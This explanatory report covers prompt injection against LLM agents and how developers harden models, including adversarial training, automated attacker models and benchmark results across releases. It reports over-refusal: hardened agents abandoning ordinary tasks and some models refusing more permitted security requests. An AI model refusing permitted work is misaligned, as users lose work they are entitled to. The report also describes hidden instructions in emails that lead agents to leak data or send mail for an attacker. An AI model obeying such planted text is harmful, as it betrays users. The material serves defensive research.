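# Attackers and improving safeguards in LLM agents: why models get harder to hijack and what still has to be controlled outside them

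## How agents are hijacked and where defenses can sit

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. An agent can do more harm than a chatbot that only answers questions, because it can also send emails, delete files and make payments. Agents read a lot of text that strangers can write, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in this text so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user.

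Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and they surround the model with software that screens its inputs or restricts its outputs. Attackers study both defenses and adapt. How well each defense holds up as attackers adapt determines how much an agent's safety can depend on the model and how much it needs limits set outside the model.

### An inbox with one bad message

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize their inbox, and one message, from a stranger, contains a hidden request to forward private mail. If the attack works, the assistant forwards the mail as though the user had asked for it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses this example in its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same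 message can go to a thousand inboxes.

The case is realistic. In a March 2026 post on designing agents to resist prompt injection, OpenAI described an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported in 2025. The attack worked in half of the tests where the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

Several steps lie between the user's request and the theft. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a loop: the model receives its prompts and writes a tool call, other software executes the call, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next call. In the inbox case the loop runs twice, and a defense can act at every step:

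1. The user asks for a summary. The model receives the request along with the system prompt, which holds the application developer's standing instructions. Whoever sets up the agent has already chosen its tools, and that choice is a defense. An assistant that only summarizes has no need to send mail, and without a sending tool it cannot forward any. Security engineers call this least privilege: giving a program only the access its task requires.
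2. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its settings. Here it asks for the recent messages. The software that executes the call can narrow it, for instance by leaving out unknown senders.
3. The tool result comes back with the stranger's message in it. A detector can inspect the result for injected instructions before the model acts on it (Anthropic calls such detectors probes), and the software can mark the text as coming from outside.
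4. The model processes everything it has received and either continues with the summary or writes a call that forwards the private mail. Its training largely determines which.
5. A forwarding call is still only text at this point. A classifier, meaning a model trained to sort inputs into categories, can judge the call. A fixed rule can block it, or the software can ask the user for approval.
6. The mail leaves. No defense can bring it back, though a log of tool calls may expose the attack in time to stop the next one.

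A model-level defense is resistance that developers train into the model, and it affects whether the model produces the summary or the forwarding call. A system-level control is any safeguard outside the model, whether a learned classifier or a fixed rule. Marking outside text has elements of both, because software adds the marks but they help only if the model takes them into account.

System-level controls have different weaknesses. A classifier learns from examples, so an attacker may find a message that it misclassifies. A rule that forbids sending mail outside the company applies whatever the attacker's message contains, but it also blocks some mail the user wanted to send. Anthropic's products often combine a probe on incoming tool results with a classifier on outgoing calls, so an attack has to get past both.

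### Why instructions and data mix

Database programmers faced a similar problem decades ago. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types in a name field into a database command, a malicious visitor can type a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used to write database commands. Programmers can reliably prevent it with a "parameterized query", which sends the command and the name separately so that the database never runs the name as a command.

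Several people noticed the parallel with SQL injection in 2022. In May, the company Preamble reported the weakness in language models to OpenAI as "command injection", and a Twitter user asked whether something like SQL injection would work on services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. The name "prompt injection" stuck in September, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about examples by Riley Goodside in which text submitted for translation made GPT-3 print something else instead. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for the fix used in databases, with one input for instructions and another for data. In April 2023, Willison added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

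A language model takes a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The system prompt, the user's request and the stranger's email all enter the same sequence, called the context. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model there is no data and there are no instructions, "only ever 'next token'". David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is confusable by nature, so the people who deploy it can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

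Developers use special markers to label which text in the context comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and they train the model to rank these sources. Researchers can test whether the model also keeps the sources distinct internally. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained small classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only from the label's effect on the activations.

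They then applied these classifiers to a conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. The model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with correct labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labeled as user text. The result depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the labels. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the measured level of this confusion, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest.

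In the inbox example, a forwarding request can therefore pass for the user's own because it reads like one, even though it is labeled as tool output. Good test scores also become harder to interpret. A model that resists an attack because it recognizes the email as outside content should also resist unfamiliar wordings, but one that resists because the attack resembles examples from its training may fail against a new wording. Ye and colleagues think current defenses depend mostly on remembered attacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, offers less specific support for this view. It finds that training models to rank instructions reduces the risk without eliminating it, and that researchers evaluated such training mainly on models outside deployed agents.

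Even if a model could perfectly separate instructions from data, it would sometimes have to decide which requests in the data to act on. Suppose the user asks the assistant to go through the inbox and do whatever the messages require. A colleague's request to forward a report is legitimate and a stranger's request for private mail is not, but the two may look much alike. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) illustrates this difficulty with pairs of professional emails that differ in a single clause, which in one version asserts authority. Two injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

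*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) concludes that whether a text counts as an injection depends on its words, the task the user authorized, and the surrounding system. Rules about what untrusted sources may cause an agent to do can limit the damage, but cases involving a malicious insider or a mislabeled source still require judgment. This seems right, and it is an argument against any filter that looks only at an email.

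### Strangers, users and jailbreaks

In the first demonstrations, the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) recognized that this would change once applications fetched web pages and mail for the model. An attacker could then plant instructions in a source the application was likely to retrieve, without touching the victim's system. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They also listed email assistants as targets and foresaw a worm that would spread by making the assistant forward copies of the malicious message.

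Two years later, 839 participants in a public contest tried to make an email assistant carry out unauthorized tool calls. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) records 208,095 distinct attacks from the contest.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer by getting the model to do what it was trained to refuse, usually to obtain content that could harm the public. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user, who may lose private data or files or have messages sent in their name. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likens prompt injection to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving up passwords.

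In March 2024 Willison warned against buying a jailbreak detector to protect against prompt injection. Such a detector looks for requests that are objectionable in themselves, but forwarding an email is an ordinary request. The inbox request is an attack because of who is asking. Willison also thinks the harm depends more on the application than on the model, since a hijacked translation app with no private data and no tools does little more than produce silly output.

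The categories do overlap. Some jailbreak techniques also defeat injection filters, and many papers still use "direct prompt injection" for attacks by the user.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of hijacking is the attack success rate. The attempt-level rate is the share of attempts that succeed, while the scenario-level rate is the share of test scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once. The two rates can differ enormously.

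Anthropic's system card reports a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 attempts per model. It succeeded twice against Claude Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios (0.07% of attempts and 14% of scenarios). It succeeded five times against Claude Opus 5, all in one scenario (0.18% of attempts and 7% of scenarios). Shade succeeded on a smaller share of attempts against Fable 5.1 but in fewer scenarios against Opus 5, and with so few successes the difference may well be noise.

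Other results measure the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, that chance would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 1% success rate would give a 63% chance over a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from failures, and a scenario in which fifty attempts have failed may be one in which every attempt fails. A measured figure for *k* attempts is therefore more reliable than one calculated from a single-attempt rate.

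The risk from an attack with a low success rate also depends on the number of targets. If an email hijacks 0.1% of the assistants that read it, sending it to a thousand inboxes will hijack one assistant on average.

All these figures depend on the attacker. A static attack comes from a fixed collection made before the defense was tested, while an adaptive attack changes based on how that defense responds. Static tests take little effort to run and are easy to repeat, but a model can do well on them because it has learned those particular patterns. Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

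### Who moves first

A developer has to release a model and its safeguards before outsiders can attack them. The attacker can then study a fixed target and needs to find only one way in that the developer did not anticipate. Nasr and colleagues named their paper after this order of moves. They also assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power, a convention in computer security that they trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

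Developers can reduce this disadvantage by attacking their own systems first. In a December 2025 post on hardening its Atlas browser, OpenAI reported finding new attack strategies internally before they appeared in real attacks. It hopes to stay ahead by using its access to the models' internals, its knowledge of its own defenses and its computing power. Real attackers also face limits that testers often remove. Anthropic notes that attackers typically do not know the details of the deployment they are targeting and risk detection with every repeated attempt.

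That risk is smaller when anyone can buy access to the model. An attacker can rehearse on a private account with an invented inbox and send the victim only the message that worked. The same attack may also work on later models. For a test of browser agents, Anthropic had attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and some of them still succeeded against newer models running without additional safeguards. The developer responds by collecting such attacks and training the next model on them.

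## How developers train models to resist hijacking

Newer models are generally harder to hijack than older ones, though Google's experience suggests that greater ability alone does little to make them so. Google DeepMind began running attacks against successive versions of its Gemini models in early 2024. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' general abilities then improved dramatically but their resistance did not improve as much. Versions that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, which makes sense because an injection is also an instruction.

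Models have become harder to hijack largely through adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The developer attacks the current model, keeps the attacks that work, and pairs each one with the behavior the model should have shown. The developer then trains the next model on these pairs and attacks it before release. Any attacks that succeed, before or after release, go into the next round of training. Developers also reuse old attacks as tests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then against its latest automated attackers.

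Developers have therefore trained each new model on many of the attacks that worked on earlier models, so it very likely resists those attacks better. How well it resists new attacks depends on how the developer finds the attacks used in training and on what behavior the training rewards.

### One round at Google

Shi and colleagues describe one full round of this cycle, which produced Gemini 2.5 in 2025. In their test, which resembles the inbox example, a user asks Gemini to summarize the latest email. The conversation also contains private information, such as a passport number, and the attack succeeds if Gemini sends it to the attacker. Another version of the test uses a calendar event instead of an email. Against Gemini 2.0 without defenses, at least one of three automated attack methods in every setting found a text that worked in more than 70% of test conversations. A highly successful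 text cost less than $10 to produce.

To build the training data, the team generated many conversations with different tools, histories and private details, so that the model would learn to resist hijacking in more than one situation. They ran automated attackers on these conversations and collected many thousands of successful injections.

Each injection then needed a correct answer, which the team got from Gemini itself. They added a warning to the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information, and kept its answers wherever the attack now failed. A separate model, which saw the user's request and the answer but not the email, helped them discard any answer that still followed the attacker. The remaining examples paired, for instance, a malicious email with a plain summary of it.

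Supervised fine-tuning on such pairs makes the model more likely to give the approved answer. Because Gemini had written the answers, they were close to its normal output, so training on them was less likely to make it worse at other things. The team combined this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard, and Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training need not damage general ability.

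They then ran each attack method again, letting it adapt to the new model. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often the best injection from each method extracted a passport number.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
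| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average, but the average overstates the model's resistance because an attacker can choose the method. Training nearly eliminated the threat from Beam Search, which produces strings of random-looking tokens. TAP has one language model rewrite an injection along several branches while another prunes the weak ones. It produces fluent text, and it still worked almost every time against the calendar tool.

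A much simpler measure, putting the warning in the prompt, did better on that last test. With it in place, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their simple test too well, and it would obstruct a user who wants the agent to pass private details to someone they trust. They recommend combining adversarial training with other protections rather than relying on it alone.

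### Ranking, preferences and rewards

Developers can use attack examples to teach a model a general rule about which instructions to follow, rather than a narrow one such as "don't send passport numbers to strangers". Wallace and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2024, the instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool output. Training examples put these sources in conflict. For instance, the user asks for a summary, an email contains an instruction to forward something, and the correct response is to follow the user. Because the rule is about sources, it should also cover attacks that nobody has seen yet.

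In practice, the rule does not always take hold. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained on this hierarchy, on AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks with prompt injection attacks. Before hardening, five static attacks succeeded against it 47% of the time on average, a higher rate than for any of the three other models in the study. The comparison between models is rough, since a weak agent may fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons that it fails at the user's. But Ye and colleagues found that, in this same model, the style of a text mattered a great deal and its label hardly at all, which limits how well the model can apply a rule based on labels.

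Another weakness of supervised fine-tuning is that it shows the model only good answers, whereas preference training pairs each good answer with a bad one. For the same contaminated email, the developer supplies one response that serves the user and one that serves the attacker, then trains the model to prefer the first. He et al. name SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign as examples. The benefit against a determined attacker can be small. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, Meta-SecAlign reduced the successes of the stronger of two adaptive attacks only from seven of 40 tasks (17.5%) to five (12.5%).

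In both methods the model learns from responses that the developer has prepared. With reinforcement learning it acts for itself, in a simulated environment with real tool calls, and receives a score at the end. He and colleagues write the usual score as

*r* = *U* × (1 − *A*),

where *U* is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and 0 otherwise, and *A* is 1 if it carried out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. The agent earns the reward only by finishing the summary without forwarding the mail. Unlike a refusal to a jailbreaker, stopping work is not a success here, because the user's request was legitimate and the email probably contains information the user needs.

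### Putting an attacker in the loop

All of these methods need a supply of attacks, and people write them too slowly, so OpenAI has turned to training language models to write them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that looks for injections that work against the agent in its Atlas browser. Before settling on an attack, this model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model can then revise and retest the draft several times. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attacks that succeed.

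Access to the agent's full reasoning gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, because it does not show that reasoning to users. Some of the attacks OpenAI found steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent finds a malicious email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

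OpenAI trains updated agents against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. In December 2025, this training produced a new version of the browser agent, which OpenAI rolled out to all Atlas users. The attacks also reveal weaknesses in monitoring and other safeguards, and OpenAI can use techniques it observes in real attacks for the same purposes. It still expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

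OpenAI's stated reason for funding this work is that users should "be able to trust a ChatGPT agent" (Fortune, 2025). Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the company was "investing heavily" in automated red teaming and reinforcement learning to reach that goal. Another reason, according to Shi and colleagues, is that developers can deploy agents in fewer settings without robust protection.

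By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an attacker model, GPT‑Red, through self-play, in which attacker and defenders train at the same time (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). OpenAI rewarded GPT‑Red whenever it caused a genuine failure, and rewarded a varied group of defending models for resisting and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT‑Red had to find new ones. Each practice scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counted as success. OpenAI used as much computing power on this training as on some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text.

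OpenAI tested its attacker model, GPT-Red, on recreated scenarios from a public contest in red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and uses it to generate attacks for training the models it releases. It used earlier versions the same way for every production model since GPT-5.3, and reports that each release has been more robust than the one before.

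For example, an early version of GPT-Red found a class of attacks that imitate the target model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, but hijacking usually comes through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out that those attacks had an average success rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's own tests. The 0.05% figure also comes from testing against the same attacker that supplied the training attacks. OpenAI used new environments for the test, but another attacker using different methods might succeed more often.

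OpenAI also used GPT-Red in adversarial training for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it brought to ChatGPT in October 2026, according to 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Sol resisted 97.13% of the indirect injections in OpenAI's test, and Luna resisted 95.80%.

### Why a fixed collection teaches too little

Google first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections optimized against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that Gemini 2.5 had not seen in adversarial training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. When Google then let the attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5, their success rate reached 94.6% in the calendar test. Shi and colleagues say they would have drawn the wrong conclusion without the adaptive attacks.

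Training rewards a model equally whether it ignores instructions in tool output or merely recognizes the tricks in its examples, so it may learn only to recognize those tricks. Even Google's adaptive test was a weak check for this, because it used the same three attack methods that had helped produce the training data. Shi and colleagues say their training may give some protection against unknown methods, but that nobody can measure how much.

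He et al. tested whether collecting more attacks helps developers train models to resist hijacking. They used two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train a language model to write injections by rewarding it for successful ones. Each generator attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 8B, across 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith looked much stronger. It succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

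The researchers then hardened the models on each collection, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, which gave four setups. They tested every hardened model on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that were not used in its training. One attack was static, and the other two were adaptive, with around 250 attempts at each task. The table gives the worst case, which is the success rate of the most successful attack, with the number of hijacked tasks in parentheses. The last column shows the same test for attacks from PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

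| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama 8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

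In three of the four setups, PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defense. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, concluded that the larger collection lost. That is fair for these two generators, but the evidence is thin. The defenses differed by eight tasks in one setup and by only one or two in the other three, one of which favored PISmith. On Llama 8B, the two collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The largest collection of all, PIPETTE's 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, gave the best defense. More attacks don't seem to weaken a defense, but they don't guarantee a strong one.

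He and colleagues think the generated attacks lack variety. Rewarding a generator for every success does not push it to find new tricks once one works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete. Both generators include a correction for this, but it is based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their generator could satisfy the correction by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the results may therefore see thousands of attacks based on only a handful of ideas.

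### Rewarding new kinds of attack

PIPETTE tries to reward the idea instead of the wording. Whenever an attack succeeds, a language model describes how it redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system turns these descriptions into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and looks for 32 basic techniques whose combinations reproduce them. This is the "dictionary". For each new attack, another language model then judges how completely the known techniques explain it, on a scale that He and colleagues convert to run from 0 to 1. Call this score *E*. The extra reward is

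*r* = *A* × (1 − *E*),

where *A* is again 1 if the attack succeeded. A successful attack with a new technique earns nearly the full bonus, a reworded old one earns almost nothing, and a failed attack earns nothing however original it is. The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the earlier techniques in it, so the generator can't collect the bonus repeatedly for one discovery or return to an old trick later.

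The researchers checked this explanation by computing the same score on an unrelated set of static attacks. If a collection covers many techniques, its dictionary should help explain attacks from elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, the score for PIPETTE's dictionary reached about 0.60, while RL-Hammer's leveled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or drifted downward after the early rounds. For Llama 8B, PIPETTE's reached 0.77 and RL-Hammer's leveled off near 0.35.

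This is consistent with the idea that variety matters, but does not prove it. Nobody has checked the judging model's scores against human ratings, and the three collections differ in size and in how the generators sampled their attacks. He and colleagues do not call poor variety the only cause. I would put most weight on the simpler result that PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest hijack rate in all four setups.

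### Agents that give up

An agent can also avoid hijacking by dropping its task whenever an email contains something that reads like a command, but then the user's work doesn't get done. This lowers the hijack rate just as real resistance does, so He and colleagues also measured how many of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks each model could finish with no attack present.

Hardening sometimes made models much worse at finishing tasks. Llama 8B finished 40% of the tasks before hardening, but about 16% after supervised fine-tuning on either of the older collections. This makes the low hijack rates of the supervised models in the table above less impressive. The widest gap in that table is between two versions of Qwen3-4B. The one trained on RL-Hammer's attacks was hijacked less often than the one trained on PISmith's, but it also finished fewer ordinary tasks (55% against 61%), so some of its apparent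 resistance may come from doing less overall.

He and colleagues attribute the problem to how little information the model gets from training. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples of good runs, but no feedback once it departs from them. Reinforcement learning does give feedback on the model's own actions, and in most cases it preserved more ability. But the usual score is a single number for the whole task, which doesn't identify the step that went wrong. An agent that ignores the injection and then stops early gets a zero, the same as one that obeys it and forwards the mail.

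PIPETTE's training method addresses this in two ways. It teaches the agent to ask, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether the planned action serves something the user authorized. Tool results may supply information for the user's goal but may not create a new goal. The other addition scores individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is. The system can therefore compare how probable each token of the agent's output would be under two different hints:

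*s* = log [ *P*(token | told to ignore the injection) / *P*(token | told to follow it) ].

Training gives a positive score to tokens that fit the user's task and a negative score to tokens that fit the attacker's. The agent learns to write as though it had received the right hint, even though it receives no hints when deployed.

With PIPETTE's attacks and this training together, Qwen3-4B finished 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, three more than before hardening, and Llama 8B finished 40, one more. Static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against both models. In an experiment on Qwen3-4B, training with PIPETTE's attacks and only the ordinary reward cut one static attack's success rate from 46% to 3.6%. Adding the checks and the token scores lowered it further, to 1.4%, but their larger effect was to raise the share of users' tasks the agent completed under attack from 45%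 to 58%.

Adaptive attackers did better. After hardening, the stronger of the two hijacked Llama 8B on 1 of the same 40 tasks, down from 7; Qwen3.6-27B on 2, down from 28; and gpt-oss-20b on 4, down from 37. With SecOPD, an earlier training defense, Qwen3.6-27B was still hijacked on 12 tasks. But hardening reduced the number of users' tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed under attack from 39 of 40 to 36.

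He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks as a stress test because simple attacks had already worked there on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages are therefore not estimates for agents in general, and a single task changes them by 2.5 points. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions were not specific to PIPETTE. A larger model, more attempts, or an attacker who had studied the defense might well find more weaknesses. The researchers ran only one round, so they could not catch weaknesses that the hardening introduced.

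Commercial models can also become too cautious, though not always in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model resists prompt injection much better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but refuses more legitimate requests. Anthropic tested Claude Code, its coding agent, on 61 permitted but sensitive security requests, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, and ran each ten times. Sonnet 5 helped 91.55% of the time, compared with 97.33% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also refused 92.37% of the malicious requests in a matching set, compared with 76.60% for Sonnet 4.6.

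Those lost requests came from the user and involved no suspicious data, so they reflect what the model will do for its own user, not a side effect of resisting injections. Greater caution doesn't always lead a model to refuse permitted requests, either. On the same test, Claude Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the malicious requests and still helped with 99.64% of the permitted ones. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models on harmless single requests. OpenAI designed over-refusal tests for the GPT-Red work and found normal abilities unaffected.

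The problem took a subtler form in GPT-6. According to 鲍, OpenAI found that its models sometimes mistook obstacles in its safety tests for prompt injections, and worried that this makes the test results harder to apply to real use. The same mistake could also cause harm outside tests. If an agent has learned to distrust all text in its environment that tries to change what it does, it may delete files from a folder despite a notice telling it not to.

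## What published tests show from one release to the next

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for most of its new models, so outsiders can track how well each one resists hijacking. Those rates have fallen steeply since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but the tests also changed over that period. A newer model can score worse than an older one because it was tested against better attacks, so a fair comparison requires the same attacks and the same setup.

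Haiku is Anthropic's cheapest line of models, Sonnet and Opus are larger, and Fable is the most capable line on general release. Mythos is the same model as Fable, with looser safeguards for vetted users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the newest release, but the most detailed injection figures below are for Fable 5.1 and the models it competed with in September.

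### The older benchmark

Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.5 on Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark from Gray Swan for agents that call tools. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attacker's chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

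Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and its results depended heavily on where the agent worked. VentureBeat reported that an attack on the model in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, with no added safeguards. When the agent used a computer's graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's computer-use test of later models also had 14 scenarios.

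ART soon became too easy for the best models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attacks on that model succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and that the rate stayed close to zero with 100. Gray Swan ran this test on 19 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute. Once the best model gets a nearly perfect score, a benchmark can't be used to tell whether the next model is better, which is probably a large part of why Anthropic moved to a different benchmark.

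ART also tested only tool use, where the newest models turned out to have the least trouble. Its attacks were becoming outdated too. Gray Swan regularly holds new attack competitions because models and attack strategies change, and it updates its benchmarks from the results.

### A new benchmark, then a larger one

The replacement is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the public competition behind it. They come from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants wrote injections to make agents running on leading models do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

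According to Anthropic, Gray Swan turned the submissions into a test by removing duplicates and keeping the attacks that worked against many of the target models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use, and Gray Swan designed them to be as difficult as the real tasks that leading models can now do. The test is static, meaning that each "attempt" is another attack from the collection.

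In the first published comparison on this benchmark, the attack success rate at 15 attempts was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against the newer Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's September system card then reported results on a larger collection. The table lists the three collections separately.

| Attack collection | Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
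|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | | 63% |
| ART | Mythos Preview | 0.1% | | | near zero |
| IPI, about 1,130 attacks | Opus 4.8 | | | 5.5% | |
| IPI, about 1,130 attacks | Opus 5 | | | 2.0% | |
| IPI, 1,804 attacks | Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | |
| IPI, 1,804 attacks | Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | |
| IPI, 1,804 attacks | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | |

Opus 5 appears twice, at 2.0% and at 4.8%. Between the two results, Gray Swan's collection grew by 670 attacks and nine scenarios, to 37 scenarios in all, and two other things changed. The model itself did not become easier to hijack over the summer.

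One was the choice of models. Participants in a competition tailor their attacks to the models in front of them, so those models later do worse on the benchmark than models that were never in the competition. To avoid this distortion, Anthropic now reports results only for models that no competition targeted. It therefore dropped some older models from the comparison, which let it use the additional attacks.

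The other change was the fallback, which hands a request to an older model when a safety classifier is triggered. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. Some of the coding scenarios look enough like hacking to trigger the cybersecurity classifier, and Opus 4.8 then answers instead of the model being tested. The 4.8% for Opus 5 therefore includes some answers from the older model.

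The new attacks probably explain most of the increase, since Anthropic found that fallbacks did not raise the success rate for either Fable model. For Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that fell back to an older model (0.06%) and in four of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself (0.07%).

Fable 5.1 has the best score in the table, but its rates are based on only five successful attacks in more than 7,000 runs. Repeating the test could easily produce half or twice as many, so a difference like that between 1.0% and 1.5% would mean nothing. The improvement over Fable 5 is much too large to be luck, though. Attacks succeeded in 1.43% of the runs that Fable 5 handled itself, about twenty times the rate for Fable 5.1.

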